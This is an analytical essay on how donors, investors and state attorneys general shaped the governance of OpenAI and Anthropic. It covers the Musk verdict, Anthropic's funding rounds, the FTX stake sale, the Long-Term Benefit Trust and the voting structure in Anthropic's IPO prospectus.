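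Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when a jury in Oakland decided after about 90 minutes that he had sued too late. The deadlines were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

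So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal, and the day after the verdict he asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could do so before the rest of the case finished. Months later she had not issued one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, and the judge has ordered mediation. His companies also have a case against OpenAI in Texas, unrelated to safety, over the use of ChatGPT on Apple's iPhones. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives its trial date as 15 March 2027.

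Musk's experience suggests that a donor who relies on a shared understanding has little leverage after leaving. Eight or nine years later, he had to prove in court what the understanding had been, against people who remembered it differently. A written condition on the gift would have helped, and so would suing promptly. By then his company also competed with OpenAI, so OpenAI's lawyer could call the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

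### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained more written commitments from OpenAI than either donor did, without giving it any money. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so both officials had authority over its charitable assets. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

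OpenAI had planned to take the for-profit business out of the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After pressure from her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to turn the business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit instead. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable, California had been ready to sue but held back after OpenAI accepted its terms. Altman had told Bonta that he would not move the company out of the state or sue if Bonta blocked the plan.

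Both officials announced in October 2025 that they would not object. The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
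- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
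- Senior company staff must be available to meet the Californian attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.

California can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to examine any change that OpenAI must give notice of. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. These terms are much harder to lose than Karnofsky's weekly visits because they belong to a public office rather than a particular person. They don't lapse if someone has a conflict of interest through marriage or falls out with the chief executive.

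The attorneys general got them because OpenAI needed their approval. A donor has that leverage only until the money arrives. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo what the two officials had approved. Their agreement therefore made it harder for Musk to win the remedies he wanted.

The conditions have gaps. Three weeks' notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto. The nonprofit can appoint directors only while it holds a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give those up. The terms require only two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so most directors can sit on both. In late 2025 the safety committee had four part-time members, including D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman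 and kept his seat.

The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit's board did try to impose its judgment once, in November 2023, and the outcome supports his view better than the absence of other attempts does. A committee that blocked a release worth billions would face pressure from the same employees, with even more money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in the restructuring but kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Until then, OpenAI's staff could still take their work to Microsoft.

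## Who paid for Anthropic's first two funding rounds, and on what terms?

When Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, they wanted to do safety research on very large AI models, which are expensive to train. Their new company, Anthropic, raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn led the first, in May 2021, but about 71% of the total came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, FTX and Alameda Research, which went bankrupt seven months after the second round.

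### How Tallinn came to lead the Series A

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Dario Amodei made contact first. Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn in 2023, reported that he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company and contacted him immediately. Tallinn would not say what they discussed. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), which relays an article in Forbes, says that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn, among others. CzechCrunch also says that the founders went to him. Both versions could be true, since the two men already knew each other. Tallinn may have got in touch when he heard the news, and Amodei may have asked him for money later.

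Tallinn defends investing in AI companies on the grounds that they will get money from others anyway. That defence is weaker if he offered his own money before anyone else was interested, and he seems to have worried about this. According to *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, Tallinn asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds before Tallinn invested. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI. This is the most direct evidence that Tallinn tried to practise displacement, rather than using the idea to explain his investments afterwards.

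Ámbito does not say whether any fund made an offer. Venture capital firms passed on Anthropic for years, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, which draws on investor documents and half a dozen people who know the company's funding rounds. The firms feared that Anthropic's unusual structure and focus on safety over sales made it a bad bet. If they were already declining to invest in the spring of 2021, Tallinn displaced hardly any other investors, and Anthropic would not otherwise have raised most of the money he put in.

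There is some evidence that Anthropic could have raised money without Tallinn. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested in the same round, so Tallinn and his fellow effective altruists were not the only willing investors. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, also lists a few small venture firms but gives no source for the names. Nobody has identified an offer that Anthropic turned down, so it is impossible to say how much of the $124 million it would have raised without Tallinn.

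Tallinn had doubts of his own. He told Semafor that it was "great to have this safety-focused thing", but also that "this is proliferation", meaning that one more company at the frontier might make all of them go faster. Anthropic's plans gave him grounds for both reactions. When Anthropic (2021) announced the round, it said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" to make large AI systems easier to understand and control. Dario Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". But Anthropic would have to build large models in order to study them.

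### What the money bought

Published figures for Anthropic's value at the Series A differ. NDTV Profit, citing the data company PitchBook, gives $461 million, as does Ámbito. Äripäev and CzechCrunch give $623 million. A figure of $550 million before the new investment has also circulated, which would mean about $674 million afterward.

The $623 million valuation has the best support. Forge bases its estimates on certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out an American company's types of shares and their terms. It estimates that Anthropic sold 48.6 million Series A shares at $2.57 each, raising $124.6 million at a valuation of $623 million, including the new money. The company was therefore valued at about $498 million before the investment, and the Series A investors together bought 20% of it.

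The gap between $461 million and $623 million may exist because the sources count shares differently. A certificate gives the number of shares a company is allowed to issue, which can be larger than the number it has issued. If PitchBook left out shares Anthropic had set aside for future employees, its total would be lower. At PitchBook's $461 million, the $124 million would have bought 27%.

Äripäev noted in 2025 that the size of Tallinn's stake after the first round was not public. Forbes estimates that he paid about $60 million over both rounds. Even if all of that had gone into the first round, he would have provided just under half of it and owned less than 10% of Anthropic.

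His shares had ordinary financial terms. They were preferred shares with a 1x non-participating preference, which meant that if somebody bought the company, each holder could either take back the original investment or convert to common shares and take a proportional part of the price. Suppose an investor had put $10 million into the Series A for a 1.6% stake. If Anthropic had sold soon afterwards for $300 million, that stake would have been worth only $4.8 million, so the investor would have taken back the $10 million. In a $2 billion sale, the investor would have converted and received $32 million.

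The shares also carried a 6% dividend, payable only if the board chose, and unpaid dividends did not accumulate. According to Forge, every later private round up to May 2026 had the same repayment and dividend terms, so Tallinn got no better financial protection than Amazon or BlackRock did later.

None of these terms concerns safety. If Tallinn negotiated any safety conditions, they would probably be in a separate agreement between Anthropic and its shareholders, because certificates mostly deal with share classes, votes and money.

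### The other investors

Anthropic named four investors besides Tallinn: Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit now called Polaris Ventures. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* links McClave to a company called Infotech, while other sources place him at the trading firm Jane Street.

NDTV Profit reported that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic's announcement names him personally and does not mention the organisation. His reasons are much less well documented than Tallinn's. He was already funding Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, so safety probably played some part. Some accounts also describe him as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, but the announcement does not mention this, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

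Demis Hassabis, the head of Anthropic's rival DeepMind, was also reportedly an early investor. He does not appear in Anthropic's announcement of either round or among the investors that Forge lists for them. The Series A announcement ends its list with "and others", so he could have bought a small stake without being named.

### Why Tallinn wanted someone else on the board

Tallinn had turned down a board seat partly because he feared a conflict of interest, and one would have arisen in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. As a director, Tallinn would have owed loyalty to Anthropic while his own institute was asking it to pause. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told Semafor that the company's policy is not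 to sign petitions. Tallinn said he was disappointed with Anthropic and the other companies he had funded.

He still wanted a board member who shared his fears, so he argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who did join the board. Muehlhauser had earlier been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked.

This arrangement gave Tallinn less than a seat of his own would have. A director has to serve the company and its stated purpose, so he can't just take instructions from the investor who suggested him, and he normally can't pass on what he hears in the boardroom. Tallinn had to rely on Muehlhauser to reach the conclusions he would have reached himself, without being able to check what Muehlhauser knew. But Muehlhauser could judge Anthropic without as large a personal stake as Tallinn's, and he didn't have Tallinn's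 conflict with the Future of Life Institute.

But he too had a potential conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and its main funder, Moskovitz, was a shareholder in Anthropic. The director meant to voice an outsider's worries therefore belonged to the same small circle as Anthropic's founders and one of its largest backers.

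### FTX's $500 million

Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B in April 2022, eleven months after the first round. It was nearly five times as large as that round, and the company had about 40 employees. Anthropic said it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power.

Bankman-Fried led the round. Anthropic named five other participants: Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Ellison ran Alameda and Singh was FTX's head of engineering, so half of the six named investors came from Bankman-Fried's companies. Anthropic did not list Moskovitz or Schmidt.

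| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Sum raised | $124 million | $580 million |
| Price per share | $2.57 | $11.23 |
| Value of Anthropic afterwards | $623 million | about $3.6 billion |
| Lead investor | Tallinn | Bankman-Fried |
| Share of the round | Tallinn: less than half | FTX and Alameda: about 86% |
| Votes and board | Muehlhauser joined the board at Tallinn's suggestion | reportedly no votes for FTX and Alameda |

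The prices come from Forge, but its entry for the Series B needs adjusting because it seems to include Google's later purchase of about a tenth of Anthropic. The entry gives a total of $981.5 million, is dated February 2023 and lists Google's investment arm among the buyers. DatacenterDynamics dates Google's purchase to late 2022. Forge's valuation of $4.02 billion includes that later money. Without it, Anthropic was worth about $3.6 billion after the April round.

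FTX and Alameda put about $500 million into the Series B, 86% of the round. They probably bought their shares in 2022, when the round took place, though news reports often date the purchase to 2021. The two sales of their stake in 2024 covered about 44.5 million shares in total, which would have cost about $500 million at the Series B price of $11.23 but only about $114 million at the Series A price.

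Bankman-Fried's companies therefore owned between 12% and 14% of Anthropic in 2022, depending on whether one counts the shares sold to Google. Dilution then reduced the stake. The managers of the bankrupt FTX put it at about 7.84% in a February 2024 court motion, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024).

Bankman-Fried's companies almost certainly could not vote these shares. Cryptonewz (2024), reporting on the sale, wrote that "The class B shares do not come with voting rights." A class is a set of shares with the same rights, whereas a series is usually the set sold in one funding round. Companies often create a separate class without votes. This is a press report, not the certificate itself, but it fits how Anthropic treated other investors. Newcomer reports that the company told investors it aimed to keep each venture firm below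 2%, so that none had outsized control. Bankman-Fried's companies owned at least six times as much, and selling them shares without votes would have let Anthropic take their money without giving up control.

Tallinn turned down a board seat, and Bankman-Fried, who invested more than anyone, got no voting rights. No FTX director joined the board either. In May 2023, when the venture capital firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C, Anthropic announced that Spark partner Yasmin Razavi had become a director. In 2026 Forbes described her as the only Anthropic investor on the board.

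Bankman-Fried's reasons for investing are unclear, and Anthropic's announcement quoted only the Amodeis. Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in effective altruism, and Fortune (2025) reports that he backed several efforts to reduce the risk of AI wiping out humanity. Concern about AI was probably one reason he invested, but a stake in a promising start-up would also have appealed to someone who only wanted profit.

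Non-voting shares were a poor way for Bankman-Fried to steer Anthropic. They make more sense if he trusted the founders and wanted their company to grow, in which case he helped by adding money, not by displacing another investor. Few others would have put in $500 million on those terms. Even after ChatGPT had made AI fashionable, Razavi wrote two long memos to win over her partners at Spark, she told Forbes, and she called the investment "a big leap of faith". According to Forge, her round was priced at $11.23 a share, the same price Bankman-Fried had paid a year earlier.

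### The bankruptcy sale

FTX and Alameda collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and money laundering. Alameda had been spending FTX customers' deposits, so some of the $500 million may well have been customers' money, although it is hard to trace particular deposits to a particular purchase.

If customers' money had paid for FTX's Anthropic shares, the customers could argue that they owned the shares and should receive all of the rise in value. If the shares belonged to the bankruptcy estate, which takes over a failed company's property, the proceeds would help to pay everyone FTX owed. Customers objected to the estate's plan to sell. The estate reached a compromise with them, and Judge John Dorsey approved the sale in February 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In June, BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million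 from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) reported that creditors were still arguing that the shares should benefit FTX's customers.

The estate tried to sell in June 2023, but the sale failed when the buyers' checks stalled. It sold the stake in two parts in 2024, both at $30 a share. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* describes the 22 March court filing, which covered about two-thirds of the stake. The estate disclosed the rest in a 31 May filing. The table combines figures from Blockworks, DatacenterDynamics and Bitcoinist, and the sums for the unnamed buyers are what remains after subtracting the named buyers' sums.

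| Filing | Buyer | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC Third International Investment Company (Abu Dhabi) | 16.7 million | $500 million |
| March 2024 | Jane Street | about 3.3 million | nearly $100 million |
| March 2024 | funds managed by Fidelity | nearly 1.5 million | $44 million |
| March 2024 | about 20 others | about 8 million | about $240 million |
| May 2024 | G Squared, a venture capital fund | 4.5 million | $135 million |
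| May 2024 | more than a dozen others | about 10.5 million | about $317 million |
| **Total** | | **about 44.5 million** | **about $1.34 billion** |

The $884 million that Fortune reports for the whole stake covers only the first sale. In total, the FTX estate received about 2.7 times what FTX and Alameda had paid. It told the court that it expected to repay customers in full, partly thanks to these shares.

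Anthropic had some say over who bought FTX's stake. According to PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, relaying CNBC's reporting, Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential investors, although they took no part in the sale talks. Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds but didn't object to all government buyers. The largest buyer, ATIC, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

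Anthropic used its influence to keep out a government it considered a security risk. It doesn't seem to have looked for buyers who worried about AI, and FTX's estate had no reason to, since its job was to raise money for creditors. The shares went to a sovereign wealth fund, a trading firm that had once employed Bankman-Fried, and many investment funds, none of which had to have the same reasons for buying as he did.

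Any stake bought for the sake of safety can stop serving that purpose when it changes hands. DeepMind's investors lost their influence because Google bought the whole company. Anthropic stayed independent, but the investor went bankrupt and the shares went to people who bought them for other reasons. An investor can also die, divorce or run out of money, and then an heir, a former spouse or a creditor may decide who gets the shares. A safety-minded owner can preserve the stake's purpose only with conditions that also bind the next owner.

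The sale did little harm to Anthropic's governance because the shares carried no votes. Abu Dhabi bought a claim on Anthropic's profits, but no more say over its directors than Bankman-Fried had. If he had negotiated ordinary voting shares, he would have had much more influence for seven months, and the estate could then have sold the votes to the highest bidder Anthropic would accept.

The loss was mainly financial. The stake's current value is hard to calculate because later share counts are not comparable with those of 2024, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. If later funding rounds had reduced the estate's 7.84% as far as 1.15%, the size of Tallinn's stake today, it would have been worth $15.6 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, nearly twelve times what the estate received. An owner who had kept the shares could have spent that money on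 AI safety if they cared about it.

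## How much say did those investors have over Anthropic afterwards?

The early investors never had much formal power over Anthropic, and they lost most of what they had. Bankman-Fried's companies reportedly had no votes, and Tallinn's stake was small and shrinking. Luke Muehlhauser, the director Tallinn had argued for, stepped down in 2024. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its founders and a body of trustees together controlled every board seat.

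An investor without votes can still influence a company by talking to the people who run it. Finding out whether that happened at Anthropic requires checking whether any of the decisions these investors cared about went their way, and why.

### Handing the board to trustees

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, a summary of a CNBC report. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, because that status doesn't make directors answerable to the public. With that status alone, only shareholders can vote out directors who neglect the public interest, so Anthropic changed who elects them.

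*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees received a special class of shares, Class T. These shares let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The trustees also got advance notice of certain board decisions that might materially affect the company.

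A Delaware company normally has to amend its certificate of incorporation to create a class like this, and shareholders have to approve the amendment. Anthropic's shareholders therefore agreed to give up, in stages, the right to choose most of the board. Nobody has published how Tallinn or Moskovitz voted, but both had good reason to approve. Their share of the votes would shrink with every funding round, while the trustees' power would grow. If they expected less cautious investors later, the trust was a way to stop those investors from controlling the board.

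The early investors also gave up a say of their own, since the trustees did not represent them and had no duty to follow their wishes. Groups of shareholders that had owned enough of the company for long enough could still enforce the trust agreement, and a supermajority could change or end the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, shortly before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's governance model better than OpenAI's, and pointed to the investors' power to end the trust as a key difference between the two.

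Outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the supermajority thresholds. If Amazon and Google held enough voting shares, a few investors who cared mainly about profit might have been able to form a supermajority. The company's charter was also unclear. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found two of its articles hard to reconcile. On its author's reading, Class T lasted indefinitely unless the trust itself decided otherwise, which the author thought "seems crazy". An early investor relying on the trust to protect Anthropic's mission could not have been sure from the public documents that it would.

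### Five kinds of share

Much of this became clear on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company files before selling shares to the public. It describes five classes of common stock, only two of which carry any claim on the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
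| A | the public, founders and other shareholders | one per share | yes |
| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires | yes |
| F | one share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | no |
| T | one share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | no |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters | no |

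General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders win any vote on these if a majority of them agree. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that their company, Founder LLC, gives each founder one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A shareholders voted, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Anthropic can sell as many new Class A shares as it likes without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

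The founders own far less of Anthropic than they control. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The other six founders each have almost the same number of shares as he does, according to a list in Financial Express, so the seven together own roughly 14%. Those Class A shares also carry votes, so the founders' total share of general votes is above 50.1%.

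Business partners' shares generally regain their votes when sold to an unconnected buyer. Anthropic plans to put at least 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, notes that the fund will receive Class N shares, so it will have no votes either. He adds that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

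### Who controls the seventh seat?

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics. The trust elects three of its four directors outright but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, HeadTopics' rewrite of an Associated Press report. The founders expect to control that committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

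Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model for more testing and the founders want to release it. The trust can replace any of its three directors who won't support a delay. If the three directors chosen by the founders back the release, the decision falls to the seventh director, whom the trust cannot remove without the committee's consent. The trust therefore has a majority only if a director acceptable to the founders agrees with it. Directors don't have to vote as the people who elected them wish, so the board might never split this way, but an investor cannot count on the trust to overrule the founders.

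The founders can also help dissolve the trust, which NPR reported takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over safety, founders and employees might "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz read the prospectus the same way. Their reading suggests that the founders' special share is not enough to win this vote by itself. If the share does count in full, the seven founders could dissolve the trust on their own.

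Early investors also lost power over the trust. Before the listing, a large enough group of investors could have ended it against the founders' wishes, but now one founder can stop them. That protects the trust from Anthropic's less cautious owners, but it also means that an investor who thinks the trustees have failed has no way to replace them.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. That would start a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic would cancel the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave, and other shareholders would then wait about a year and a half. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so ordinary shareholders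 could not replace all of their directors in one year. The trust would keep its Class T share, and with it control of most board seats.

### What 1.15% of Anthropic can do

Forbes estimates Tallinn's stake at 1.15%. If every share in Anthropic carried a vote, a holder of 1.15% would have that percentage of the 49.9% of general votes that the founders' special share leaves over:

1.15% × 0.499 = 0.57%

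The true figure is higher, because Class N shares don't vote. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Amazon would own 14.7% of all Anthropic's stock and 33.9% of Class N. Class N must therefore be about 43% of the stock (14.7 ÷ 33.9), which leaves about 57% in Class A. If all of the investor's shares are Class A, they are about 2% of that class and carry about 1% of the general votes:

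1.15% ÷ 0.566 × 0.499 = 1.01%

The difference hardly matters in practice. Even if every Class A shareholder other than the founders voted together, the founders would outvote them. The investor also has no vote on the directors whom the trust elects. Outside shareholders' votes could decide something only if the founders deadlocked, because the founders' special share would then generally follow the Class A vote. In that case the outcome would be open, and the investor would have about 2% of the vote.

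The listing did give a holder of this size one new power. Previously, a 1.15% holder needed allies to reach the 2% required to sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Now the $2 million threshold for listed companies applies, and the holder's stake alone is worth many times that. The right to sue is still weak, because Delaware law protects directors who have informed themselves, have no personal interest in the matter and reach a decision that a sensible person could defend. Profit-minded shareholders can also sue, arguing that a cautious board has neglected their interests.

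### Claude's delay and the promise about the frontier

The release of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is the best place to look for early influence. Anthropic had a version in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. The delay gave OpenAI a head start, a sacrifice of the kind that safety-motivated investors had hoped for.

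Tallinn did not say he had asked Anthropic to wait, though, and the founders' own worries about safety were reason enough to do so. Muehlhauser may have argued for patience on the board, but no minutes or emails are public. The investors' money may have mattered more than their advice, because after its second funding round Anthropic could afford to go without customers for a while. If so, any patient investor could have had the same effect, whether or not they worried about AI.

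Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026, when it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and kept the original for selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them to delay. He warned that the delay came "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". He did not mention the early investors.

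Moskovitz and a few others have recalled Dario Amodei telling them privately, in Anthropic's early years, that the company would not push the frontier forward with the models it released. The subject came up in public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on many tests. The assurance is hard to assess because these are memories of conversations, and Amodei may have been describing a plan that his listeners took as a promise. Anthropic's published safety policies contain no such commitment.

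Whatever Amodei said, Anthropic does not stay behind the frontier now. He describes its strategy as a "middle way" between not building the technology and building it too fast, and argues that the company must also succeed commercially so that AI companies compete on safety. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. An investor who put money in because he believed the company would stay behind the frontier had no written commitment to enforce. Even a director with a vote would have struggled to stop the company from releasing its best product.

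### The pause letter and the dropped pledge

Anthropic's refusal to sign the pause letter of March 2023 is clearer evidence, because the letter came from Tallinn's own institute and he wanted the company to sign. Anthropic cited its policy on petitions and said it was helpful for people to be debating different approaches to safety. Signing would have been easy in itself, but signing and then carrying on would have looked hypocritical, and stopping alone would have been a large sacrifice. The refusal shows how little an investor's public wishes counted when he had no vote, but it is weaker evidence about private persuasion on smaller matters.

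Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 went against what these investors wanted on a much more important question. It dropped the company's 2023 pledge to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

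Some critics connect the change to Anthropic's rising valuation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the binding commitment existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion and was still in place in September 2025, when the company was worth $183 billion. Anthropic removed it at $380 billion. The post does not claim that the valuation caused the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* goes further, arguing that a company that has just taken $30 billion from investors who expect rapid growth cannot stop on its own while its competitors carry on.

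That argument is plausible, but Anthropic said its old commitments were not realistic, and competition alone could have led it to that conclusion. If a rival would have built the dangerous model anyway, pausing might have reduced Anthropic's influence without making anyone safer. This is close to Tallinn's own reason for investing in AI companies. Under either explanation, the early investors had no visible influence. Shareholders did not vote on the policy, and neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz is known to have been consulted.

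### Calls for a slowdown

Since then, Anthropic's public position has moved closer to theirs in one respect. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. In September, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development.

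Since 2023, Tallinn had been asking for a slowdown that covered everyone, so he might claim some credit. But Amodei had been warning about AI for years, and by 2026 Anthropic had much stronger evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. The company could have changed its mind without hearing from any shareholder. The offer also depends on the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own.

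Amodei sounded less conditional on the day of the listing. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted by Hindustan Times, and he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. These positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to release models it thinks are unsafe and still move as fast as its competitors with models it thinks are safe. But Anthropic decides which models are safe, and it removed the written rule that outsiders could have used to tell when it ought to stop.

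### What Tallinn and Moskovitz concluded

By April 2023, Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed", as he told Semafor. He complained of companies whose leaders worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the danger. He still thought Anthropic was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen", and he praised its support for government oversight and Constitutional AI, its method of training Claude to follow a written set of principles. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train them.

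His opinions of the company and of the plan do not conflict. He may have picked the most careful developer and still failed, because the danger he feared came from competition between several companies, and owning part of one gave him no control over the others. He may also have had little to do with Anthropic being careful. As a shareholder he had an interest in speaking well of the company, so his criticism is stronger evidence than his praise.

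On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

The same report confirms that he had been a board observer. He probably had better access to Anthropic's leaders than any other outside shareholder without a board seat, yet he ended up making his case in a newspaper. He may have persuaded them to take precautions that nobody has made public, but he evidently did not get his way on speed, which he now names as his main complaint.

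Moskovitz had little financial reason to criticise the company, and he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. A spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Whoever runs it now holds any votes that come with those shares, and outsiders can't tell whether they share his views on safety. Other people worried about AI might blame Moskovitz for helping to start Anthropic, and concern for his reputation might affect how strongly he criticises the company, but he was already voicing the same worry on social media.

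### Anthropic's case for keeping investors out

Anthropic argues that its mission is safer if investors can't interfere with it. In the prospectus, it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to UA.News, the company warned buyers that the structure would make it harder to remove directors or carry out an unwanted merger. Amazon and Google were due to own 28.4% of Anthropic between them after the listing, and neither has a vote. If early backers had won strong shareholder rights, Anthropic might have had to offer the same rights to much larger investors who wanted faster growth.

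DeepMind's history supports this argument. Its investors could sell the whole company to Google, and after that neither they nor the founders could keep it independent. A buyer could not take over Anthropic that way without the founders' agreement. Gadinis compared Anthropic with Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and selling to him at a high price, as their duty to shareholders required. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price.

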